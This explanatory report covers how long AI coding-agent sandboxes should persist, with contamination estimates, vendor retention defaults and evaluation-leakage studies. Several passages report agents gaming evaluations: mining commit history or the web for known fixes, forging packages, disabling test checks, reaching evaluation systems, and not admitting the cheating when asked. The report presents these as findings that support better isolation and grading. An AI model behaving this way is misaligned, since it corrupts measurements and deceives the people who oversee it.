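Operators can test for forgotten connections with a harmless marker. One test job tries to write a random phrase to every service it can reach, including caches, logs and memory files. The control plane then ends the job and clears the stores as usual. A second test job, with an ordinary agent's permissions, searches for the phrase. If it finds the phrase, some store has survived the cleanup. Running the two jobs at the same time tests whether agents can reach each other before any cleanup.

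## How much does a fresh start for each job reduce contamination?

A fresh workspace for each job prevents most contamination between jobs if the workspace is the only thing they would otherwise share, but much less if they can also write to a common store. A short calculation shows the size of both effects. Measurements are scarcer, and most come from evaluations of AI models, where a leftover file can change a score.

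### An illustration with 100 jobs

The probabilities here are invented. Suppose an operator runs 100 jobs one after another, and each has a 1% chance of being contaminated from outside, for example by a malicious package. A contaminated workspace stays contaminated until the operator resets it. A job counts as exposed if its workspace is contaminated at any point while it runs.

Without resets, job k escapes only if neither it nor any earlier job picked anything up. The chance of that is 0.99^k, so the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.99^k. This is 1% for the first job and 63% for the hundredth. Adding up all 100 chances gives the expected number of exposed jobs:

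100 − (0.99 + 0.99^2 + … + 0.99^100) = 100 − 99 × (1 − 0.99^100) ≈ 37.2

With a reset every ten jobs, the same sum covers only ten jobs at a time. Each group has an expected 10 − 99 × (1 − 0.99^10) ≈ 0.53 exposed jobs, so ten groups have about 5.3. With a reset after every job, the expected number is 100 × 0.01 = 1. More frequent resets can't lower it, because the remaining exposure comes from contamination that arrives while a job is running.

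Now suppose every job gets a fresh workspace but reads from a shared store, such as a build cache. A job contaminated from outside has a 50% chance of passing the contamination to the store, and every later job then picks it up. While the store is clean, each job has a 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 chance of contaminating it, so the store is still clean when job k starts with probability 0.995^(k−1). Job k escapes if the store is clean and the job picks up nothing itself. Its chance of exposure is therefore 1 − 0.99 × 0.995^(k−1), and the sum over 100 jobs is:

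100 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.995^100) / 0.005 ≈ 21.9

| Arrangement | Exposed jobs out of 100 | Exposed jobs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No reset | 37.2 | 901 |
| Reset every ten jobs | 5.3 | 53 |
| Reset after every job | 1 | 10 |
| Reset after every job, with a shared store | 21.9 | 803 |
| The same, with the store cleared every ten jobs | 3.2 | 32 |

Over 1,000 jobs, the shared store cancels most of the benefit of the resets. A store that nobody clears will eventually become contaminated, and every job after that is exposed. Making it harder to write to the store mainly delays this. If the chance of passing on contamination falls from 50% to 5%, the number of exposed jobs drops from 22 to 3.4 in the first 100, but still reaches 221 in 1,000.

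The calculation assumes that jobs are independent, each has the same chance of contamination, and every reset restores a clean state. In practice, one malicious package can reach hundreds of jobs on the same day, and a contaminated base image would expose all of them. The calculation also assumes that contamination affects every later job, which is often too pessimistic. A leftover date library matters only to jobs whose tests need it, and an exposed job may be unharmed.

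### Leftovers that changed a score

The effect of leftovers is easier to see in an evaluation than in ordinary work, because an operator runs the same task many times and a program scores each attempt. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published in January 2026, advises starting each attempt from a clean environment because leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can distort the results in either direction. In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the Git history of earlier attempts. If the date repair were such a task, the second agent could look up the first agent's commit. Anthropic does not report how many tasks this affected or how much it raised the scores.

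Shared state also makes results look more certain than they are. If ten attempts fail because an earlier job filled the disk, they reveal one fault in the setup and almost nothing about the agent.

A more exact measurement comes from SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used collection of programming tasks based on real changes to open-source projects. The original version ran the grading program in the sandbox that the agent had just used. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) instead saves the agent's work as a patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the task's image and runs the tests there.

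Some agents that could not download a package built a fake one or altered the local package cache. Google's Gemini did this in three of the 642 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight model Inkling also forged a package. All of these attempts passed in the used sandbox and failed in the fresh one. The three tasks account for only about half a percentage point of Gemini's score, but the effect could be much larger. Dan and colleagues note that a scripted agent could pass without editing any source code by replacing the Python program with one that always reports success.

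Leftover files can also make correct work fail. In one kind of failure, a compiled copy of the unrepaired code remained in the sandbox, and the grading program loaded it instead of the agent's repair. In a separate comparison of agent software, the researchers graded 5,778 attempts in the same sandboxes the agents had worked in. In 13 attempts, the agent had rebuilt a component with a different version of a tool than the grader used, and the grader crashed.

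Grading in a fresh sandbox does not catch a fake library included in the patch, because the patch carries it into the new sandbox. Dan and colleagues therefore also inspect the patches for signs of forgery.

Small differences between fresh and reused machines need careful interpretation because computing resources also affect scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the fewest resources. An operator who compares fresh workspaces with reused ones has to give both the same memory and processing time, or the effect of resources could hide the effect of a fresh start.

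### A clean workspace that contains the answer

A new workspace can still contain the solution. Many programming evaluations use bugs that a project fixed years ago. The evaluator copies the repository and resets the files to the version before the fix, but the copy may still contain every later commit, including the fix.

An agent can find the fix without trying to cheat. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair a program for cleaning up web pages. The bug description suggested that an earlier version had worked, so the agent searched the commit history for the issue's number, as a human programmer might. It found a commit containing exactly the change it needed.

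Version history gives away answers in many evaluations, and OpenAI named it as a common source of its models' shortcuts. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports the same leak in SWE-Bench Pro and in the published setup code or images of three other collections of programming tasks.

In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on SWE-Bench Pro. They ran each model five times on all 731 public tasks, first in the official containers and then in containers with the same files but no later history. Internet access was off in both cases, so the agents could not find the fixes online. The table shows some of the results.

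| Model | Solved with later history | Solved without it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | −14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | −6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | −3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | −3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | −0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | +0.5 |

Most of the other models changed by about a point or less, which is within ordinary variation. The size of the change depends on whether an agent habitually reads history. When Gupta and colleagues told the agents to inspect the history before editing, Qwen3.6 27B solved 66.8% of the tasks, compared with 49.7% in the cleaned containers under its usual instructions.

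*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern on 300 tasks in several programming languages. The software that built the containers had removed later commits from Python projects but not from the others. After the researchers removed the remaining later commits, none of the eight models scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell the most, by 8 points.

Agents also find fixes online. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, who works at the coding-tool company Cursor, describes using a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. According to the audit, the agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of the attempts and in the repository's history in 9%. When Cursor removed the history and blocked most internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.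 Cursor applied both restrictions together, so these figures don't show how much of the drop came from removing the history.

The score fell by much less than the share of attempts that used a known fix, because agents also look up answers to problems they can solve on their own. Dan and colleagues also found that one model with network access had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it still solved 237 of those after they blocked GitHub.

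The two studies report different results for Opus 4.6. Jain found a drop of less than one point on SWE-Bench Pro from removing the history and blocking the internet, while Gupta and colleagues found a drop of 6.9 points from removing the history alone. The studies used different agent software and instructions, and Jain notes that telling a model to keep working without stopping increased its attempts to find the answer. A drop measured in one setup therefore may not carry over to another, even with the same model.

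The usual fix is to delete the repository's commit history and start a new one with a single commit. This is safer than removing only the later commits, because an older commit to a different file may already contain the same repair. Cursor restores the original history for scoring after the agent has finished.

Installed software can also reveal a fix. In one of Jain's examples, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool, using the copy in its container. The bug didn't appear because the container was built after the fix. The agent concluded the problem was already solved and went looking for the solution. To prevent this, an evaluator needs packages from before the fix as well as a repository without later commits.

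In ordinary work, an agent should usually have the commit history. For the date repair, an old commit might explain why the function handles the end of the month that way. OpenAI notes that users often want the agent to find a shortcut, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones in training. An operator can remove the history for a test and keep it for real jobs.

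### Cheating within a single job

Fresh workspaces have little effect on cheating that needs nothing from an earlier job. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations, where a model has to find hidden text by attacking a simulated system within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for this behavior tried to cheat at least some of the time. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the evaluation software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%.

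In one case, a mistake in the setup had made the task impossible. The model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert but did no damage. The task would have been just as impossible in a new sandbox.

AISI used a language model to find the attempts and treats its figures as lower bounds. Asking the models themselves was less reliable because they did not consistently admit what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time.

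Successful cheating was rarer in older records from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a 2025 review of its evaluation logs, Hamin and Edelman found that agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of security puzzles. On SWE-bench Verified, agents succeeded by looking up or installing newer versions of the code in at least 0.1% of runs, and by disabling checks in the tests in at least 0.2%. The highest rate was 4.8%, in an internal evaluation where agents crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

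These rates are hard to compare with AISI's or Jain's because AISI counted attempts, Hamin and Edelman counted successes, and Jain counted runs in which the agent retrieved a known fix, whether or not it passed. But most of the behavior they describe takes place within one job, so an operator who wants trustworthy scores needs to restrict the network and check the records as well as reset the workspace.

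### Servers that restore themselves

Research on regularly restoring machines began long before AI agents. In "self-cleansing intrusion tolerance" (SCIT), developed at George Mason University, several virtual servers take turns handling requests. After a fixed period, the system takes a server offline and restores it from a clean image while another takes its place. It does this whether or not anyone has detected an intrusion.

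The main measure in this research is exposure time, which is how long a server stays online between restorations. In *Securing web servers using self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT)*, Bangalore and Sood (2009) reduced it from several months to less than a minute, with little effect on response times in load tests. However, the operator chooses the exposure time. In an article published by Symantec, SCIT's developers stress that they define it by elapsed time alone, not by detected intrusions. Bangalore and Sood's result therefore shows that rapid restoration is practical, but not how many attacks it prevents.

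In a later experiment, Nagarajan and Sood studied what accumulates on a web server between restorations (*SCIT Based Moving Target Defense Reduces and Shifts Attack Surface*, 2014). They counted the parts of the server that an attacker might use, such as running processes, open network ports and files with weak access rules.

| State of the server | Parts an attacker might use | New security issues |
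|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 1,537 | – |
| After 4 hours of use | 1,565 | 6 |
| After 32 days of use | 1,699 | 68 |

Restoring the server every four hours kept the increase below 2%, compared with about 11% over 32 days. Of the 162 new parts that appeared in 32 days, 28 appeared in the first four hours. Part of the growth probably comes from starting the server and using it for the first time, so restoring it more often might not remove that part. The experiment used a single computer running Windows Vista and gave every part equal weight, so the counts are a rough guide to the risk of an attack.

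Nagarajan and Sood also describe an earlier test in which restoration interrupted an attack. Switching to a clean server took 44 seconds, and the intruder then needed 166 seconds to find the new server and start guessing passwords again. The test used ready-made attack tools, so the 166 seconds don't include the time it takes to develop an attack.

Frequent restoration can sharply reduce a system's capacity. *n-m-Variant Systems* (2019) tested a system that refreshed half of the servers used for every web request. One setting, calculated to resist attack for 108 seconds, reduced the number of requests the system could handle by 65%. Another, calculated to resist attack for 12 days, reduced it by 83%. Both calculations assumed that 10% of the traffic was malicious.

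Restoration can support a stronger guarantee when several machines do the same work and compare answers. *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (Castro and Liskov, 2000) describes a service that runs as copies on several machines and regularly restores each copy. The service can survive any number of faults over its lifetime, provided fewer than a third of the copies become faulty within one short period. Agent sandboxes normally lack this protection because only one machine does each job. Running the date repair in four sandboxes and comparing the patches would not provide it either, because the same malicious library could affect all four.

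These systems reset on a timer, whereas a disposable sandbox is replaced after each job. A server that handles 100 requests per second and restores itself every minute serves 6,000 requests between resets, and an early request could affect all the later ones. An agent's sandbox may stay online for 59 minutes, a much longer exposure time, but it protects better against contamination through the workspace because no second job uses it.

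### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared security incidents between jobs whose machines were destroyed after each job and similar jobs whose machines were kept. OpenAI tightened its sandboxes after the July 2026 incident, but it also changed network access, monitoring and shared services, so comparing incidents before and after would not isolate the effect of any one measure.

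Such a study would need to be very large because incidents are rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 jobs on kept machines leads to an incident, and destroying the machines halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 470,000 jobs in each group. An operator running 1,000 jobs a day would need more than two and a half years to run them all. The study would need even more jobs because those that share a kept machine are not independent.

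The results could also be misleading, because investigators can find a hidden program on a kept machine months later but not on a destroyed one. The group with destroyed machines might then appear to have fewer incidents only because nobody could discover them. Both groups would need equally complete logs stored outside the sandbox.

A smaller experiment could use the harmless marker that reveals forgotten connections to measure how contamination spreads. An operator could plant the marker in a random 1% of jobs and count how many later jobs encounter it with no resets, with a reset every ten jobs and with a reset after every job. The results with per-job resets would replace the invented probability of writing to a shared store with a measured one. The experiment would not show how likely real contamination is to arrive from outside or what share of exposed jobs come to harm.

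## Should a workspace ever be kept between jobs?

Nobody has measured how many incidents disposable machines prevent, but any operator can time how long a new machine takes to set up. If every job starts with ten minutes of installing the same software, operators may be tempted to keep the machine between jobs. One hosting company argues that they should keep machines by default.

### The case for a lasting computer

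In *Code And Let Live*, published in January 2026, Fly.io says that "ephemeral sandboxes are obsolete". It argues that agents need computers that keep their files and remain available after a job ends. Fly.io sells such computers, called Sprites, and says so in the essay. A Sprite starts with 100 GB of storage, stops accruing charges when idle, and lasts until its owner deletes it.

The simplest argument for keeping a workspace is that it saves time. A programmer who finishes one change starts the next on the same computer, with every tool in place, while an agent in a disposable sandbox may have to install everything again. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache*, describes an extreme case. Setting up an application written in Elixir often took 13 minutes or longer, so a change of a few lines took 15 minutes.

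Sandboxes also have time limits. Fly.io guesses in its essay that 99% of agent runs need less than 15 minutes, but some useful ones need far more. In one such run, an agent wrote documentation for a programming interface by building and testing the examples one at a time. Ma's *What we’ve learned building cloud agents* describes a system at the coding-tool company Cursor that supports runs lasting days or weeks.

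According to Fly.io, teams that can't rely on files staying in place set up databases and file stores outside the sandbox, or have agents write "plan files" to carry information from one session to the next. Deleting workspaces may therefore push teams toward less secure storage, though Fly.io's essay doesn't make this argument. Many agents may share an outside store, as they did OpenAI's package registry, whereas a disk inside one agent's machine can belong to that agent alone.

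Finally, an agent that stays on the machine where its program runs can read the error logs and repair the program. Fly.io's Phoenix.new works this way. The essay also describes a program that Claude wrote to manage devices for the author's family. A month later, the program was still running on the same Sprite.

Most of these arguments support longer jobs or better storage, and don't require one job to inherit another's machine. A task that takes three days can have its own sandbox for three days. The device-management program needs a permanent host because it is a product in use, but the next coding job can run elsewhere. Only the argument about repeated setup applies directly to separate jobs, and Fly.io's own figures weaken it. A Sprite starts in about a second and returns to a saved state in about another second, so a new job could start from a clean, prepared state instead of repeating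 the setup.

### What an old workspace collects

NVIDIA's red team warns that a sandbox in long use fills up with downloaded packages, generated scripts, stored credentials and private code from earlier projects. An intruder who gains control of the agent can use all of it. Suppose the date repair runs on a machine where an agent worked on the company's billing system last week. A malicious date library could read the billing code and any key that job saved. Keeping a workspace therefore endangers the data of past jobs as well as the results of future ones, even if every earlier job was harmless.

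NVIDIA suggests two ways to prevent this. An operator can create a new sandbox for each task or even each command, or destroy and rebuild the sandbox on a schedule, such as weekly for a virtual machine. NVIDIA advises organizations to choose between them by weighing setup time and inconvenience for developers against the risk of accumulation.

With weekly rebuilds, an agent that does 20 jobs each working day completes 100 jobs in the same workspace. For 100 jobs, the earlier model, with its invented 1% risk, gave 37 exposed jobs instead of one. A key saved on Monday morning also stays available all week. Weekly rebuilding makes more sense for a machine that runs a few jobs from the same project.

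GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* recommends that customers who supply their own machines use each machine for only one job.

### Four compromises

Harm from one job can spread to later jobs, to jobs running at the same time, and to outside systems. None of the four common compromises stops it from reaching outside systems, because an agent can still leak a key or export bad code while it works. They differ in how well they protect later jobs and jobs running at the same time.

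| Arrangement | Spread to later jobs | Spread to jobs running at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot after trusted setup | Closed, if no job can change the snapshot | Open through shared services |
| Pool of prepared machines, each used once | Closed, if no used machine returns to the pool | Open through shared services |
| Durable disk with restore points | Open | Open through shared services and shared disks |
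| One workspace per conversation | Open within the conversation | Open through shared services |

Taking a snapshot after setup removes most of the repeated work without keeping anything an agent did. Cursor's *Cloud Agent Builds* describes a typical version. Cursor starts a machine from the customer's base image, copies in the latest code, runs the installation command and saves the disk. New agents start from the most recent successful build, so a failed installation doesn't replace a working environment.

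According to Cursor's *Cloud agents start 3x faster with builds*, published in August 2026, setup for a large repository could previously take several minutes. Cursor now prepares a new build every hour by default. Cursor's own environments start ten times faster, and the model's first output arrives three times sooner. Cursor doesn't give the times behind these ratios.

If the Elixir application ran 1,000 jobs a day and each spent 13 minutes on setup, setup would use about 217 hours of machine time a day. An hourly build would cut that to 5.2 hours.

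A bad package or a secret in the snapshot still reaches every job that starts from it. Cursor adds users' personal secrets only when an agent starts, but makes a team's shared secrets available during the build. Cursor also warns that the installation command may run on a disk that an earlier run has prepared. A new build might therefore keep something harmful from an old one, so after an incident the operator should rebuild from a base image known to be clean.

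Snapshots also go out of date. TanStack's toolkit lets a developer set a maximum age, such as 24 hours, but without that setting it keeps using the same snapshot indefinitely. GitHub avoids this by running the customer's setup steps at the start of every session. Sessions therefore start more slowly, and if a step fails, the agent skips the remaining steps and starts work in a partly prepared environment.

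A pool of prepared machines shortens the wait further. The operator starts the machines in advance and gives each one to a single job. According to an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, building a realistic environment from scratch takes tens of seconds, mostly to install packages, so a pool of bare machines helps very little. Each project needs its own prepared machines, and the operator has to replace them when the project's packages change.

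The size of the pool depends on how quickly jobs arrive and how long preparation takes. If 1,000 jobs arrive evenly over an eight-hour day, one starts about every 29 seconds. If preparation takes five minutes, the operator needs about ten machines in preparation at any moment to keep up. To absorb a burst of 50 jobs, the operator also needs 50 finished machines waiting, which would use 200 GB of memory at 4 GB each.

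Cursor creates machines for new agents by duplicating one that is already running. This is faster than restoring from disk, but the copies need the same precautions as multiple machines restored from the same memory snapshot.

Fly.io recommends a durable disk with restore points, and Vercel provides one by default, according to Vercel's *Snapshots*. Restore points don't help against a planted program that nobody has found, and even after the owner finds the program, they may not know which restore point is free of it.

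An operator can reduce the risk by keeping one folder and replacing the rest of the machine. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026) introduced this option for its agent-hosting service, with up to 1 GB per session. AWS's *Persist session state across stop/resume with a filesystem configuration (Preview)* explains that a resumed session gets a new machine with the saved folder attached, and that no other session can read that folder. An altered system tool would disappear with the old machine, but AWS also suggests installing a project's packages in the saved folder, where an altered test program would remain.

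Sandboxes that share a disk can also overwrite each other's work. Docker's *Use cloud sandboxes* describes how several sandboxes can use the same "volume", a disk that persists independently of them. Docker saves the volume when a sandbox exits, so the last one to exit overwrites what the others saved. A faulty agent could accidentally destroy the others' work, and a hostile one could replace it.

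A kept workspace can also disappear. A Cursor user, durden, reported one such loss in *Cloud Agent running for >1 hour just disappeared*, and Cursor's staff confirmed that the company had lost the virtual machine and rebuilt it from the environment snapshot.

TanStack keeps one workspace per conversation by default. If the user asks for the date repair and then for leap year handling, the agent continues with the same files. Leftovers can affect later requests in that conversation but not other conversations. Replacing the machine between the two requests would also help less than usual, because the model would still read the earlier conversation, including any prompt injection in it.

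This changes if the user gives the agent more authority partway through. Suppose the third request is to publish the repaired program, which requires a publishing key. A tool that the malicious date library altered during the first request could then steal the key. The user should start a new conversation with a new workspace for the third request and carry over only the approved patch.

The boundary between conversations also depends on the software that assigns workspaces. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* notes that AWS does not check which user a session belongs to, so the customer's software must prevent two users from receiving the same session. Cloudflare's *Sandbox lifecycle* suggests that one long-lived sandbox per user is often enough. That is a wider boundary, because a user may work on both a stranger's code and a company's private code in the same sandbox.

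### How long current services keep things

Service providers consider cost and responsiveness as well as security when choosing how long a workspace lasts. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings* suggests a maximum of 30 minutes for development work to save money, and 2 to 4 hours for interactive chat to balance responsiveness with cost. The machine's lifetime also doesn't determine everything that is kept between jobs. Cursor's *Security overview* lists separate rules for the running machine, disk snapshots, conversations and secrets. Google's *Environment setup* describes a short-lived machine for each task of its coding agent, Jules, and a snapshot that later tasks reuse.

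The table gives the defaults in the services' documentation.

| Service | Lifetime of the machine | What the service keeps | When it deletes what it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex cloud | One task | The container's state after setup | After up to 12 hours, or when the customer changes the setup script, variables or secrets |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | One session of at most 59 minutes | The session log, and notes about the repository if the customer turns on Copilot Memory | The overview gives no date |
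| Google Jules | One task | A snapshot, if the customer provides a setup script | The setup guide gives no date |
| Cursor cloud agents | Until the machine has been idle for an unspecified time | Disk snapshots and the conversation | Snapshots after 90 days without use; conversations when the customer asks |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, on microVMs | 15 minutes of idle time or 8 hours in total | Nothing, unless the customer adds session storage | Storage after 14 days without use, or when the customer updates the agent's software |
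| Cloudflare Sandboxes | Until the sandbox has been idle for 10 minutes | Nothing, unless the customer makes a backup | Backups expire after 3 days, but the customer has to delete the data |
| Docker Cloud Sandboxes | 1 hour, which the customer can extend to 24 | Memory and disk, if the sandbox can be resumed | When the customer deletes the sandbox |

Several of these limits are looser than they look. Cursor extends a snapshot's life by another 90 days each time an agent starts from it, so a snapshot in regular use never expires. According to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*, customers can't delete a snapshot on demand. If an access key ends up in one, the customer has to revoke the key, because the copy could remain for three months.

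AWS's eight-hour limit applies to the machine, and a session can continue on a new one. Session storage keeps the files until the session goes unused for 14 days or someone updates the agent's software. InfoQ (2026) reports that a newer AWS option allows sessions of up to 14 days and can place several agents on one host so that they can work together closely. This option suits jobs that need more than eight hours or a lot of memory, but it gives up the separate microVMs that normally isolate agents from each other.

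Cloudflare's default is stricter, because a sandbox loses all its contents after ten minutes of inactivity. A control plane that reuses a sandbox's name therefore reaches the old files only if the next request comes sooner or the developer has set the sandbox to keep running. Backup files, however, remain until the customer deletes them or sets a rule to do so, even though Cloudflare's software will not restore an expired backup. Cloudflare offers backups because copying a repository and installing its packages can take minutes, according to its *Backup and restore API for Sandbox SDK* (2026).

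Docker keeps the most by default, because a stopped sandbox retains its memory and disk, including any secrets in them. Docker doesn't charge for computing time while the sandbox is stopped, so customers have little financial reason to delete it. They can tell Docker to delete the sandbox when the hour ends or as soon as the agent exits. With the second option, if the connection drops before the agent exits, Docker keeps the sandbox and prints the command for removing it.

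A stricter rule can work for ordinary coding. Mistral's *Limits and lifecycle* says the company's web-based coding agent deletes the sandbox's files at the end of a session and can't resume the session. The session's history survives, but the agent's work is lost unless the agent has committed it to GitHub.

Short idle limits can cut off working agents. The post on tianpan.co notes that an agent waiting for a long answer from its model looks much like an abandoned one. It recommends suspending a machine that seems idle before deleting it, so that a wrong guess does little harm. AWS instead lets the agent's software report that it is still busy. A hostile agent could presumably send the same report, so the operator still needs to set a fixed maximum lifetime for the machine.

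### Choosing a lifetime

Whether to keep a workspace depends first on what the agent will read and run. A job that involves bug reports from strangers, public web pages or unreviewed packages needs its own workspace, which the operator destroys afterward. Few coding jobs have fully trusted inputs, because even a company's private project usually depends on public packages. If setup is slow, the operator should prepare a better snapshot rather than reuse the workspace.

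A workspace should never pass from a job with fewer permissions to one with more, because a harmless-looking leftover from the first job may be able to use the second job's credentials. It also shouldn't pass from a job with more permissions to one with fewer unless the operator is certain that no credentials remain.

Operators should use rebuild time to choose only among arrangements that are safe enough on the other two counts. If setup takes a few seconds, the operator can start from the base image every time. If it takes minutes, a snapshot after setup is usually worth taking, and a pool helps when people are waiting for the agent to start. Keeping a used disk is reasonable mainly when rebuilding takes hours and the jobs all belong to one project with the same people, inputs and permissions.

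| Job | Inputs | Credentials | Time to rebuild | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date repair | Company code and one public package | None | Seconds | New sandbox from the base image |
| Small changes to the Elixir application | Company code and listed packages | None | 13 minutes | New sandbox from a snapshot after setup |
| Sorting public bug reports | Text from strangers | Permission to label reports | Seconds | New sandbox for each report, with no shared cache |
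| Follow-up requests about one patch | Same as the first request | Same as the first request | Minutes | One workspace for the conversation |
| Publishing a release | Reviewed source code | Publishing key | Any | New sandbox that no earlier job could influence |
| Analysis of a company's own data over several weeks | Company data and approved tools | Read-only access to the data | Hours | Durable disk for this project, with a weekly rebuild |

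In the last case, the processed data probably takes longer to recreate than the installed software. The operator can rebuild the machine from its base image each week and copy back only the data files, after checking them like any other artifact. This saves hours of computing without bringing back old programs, settings or credentials.
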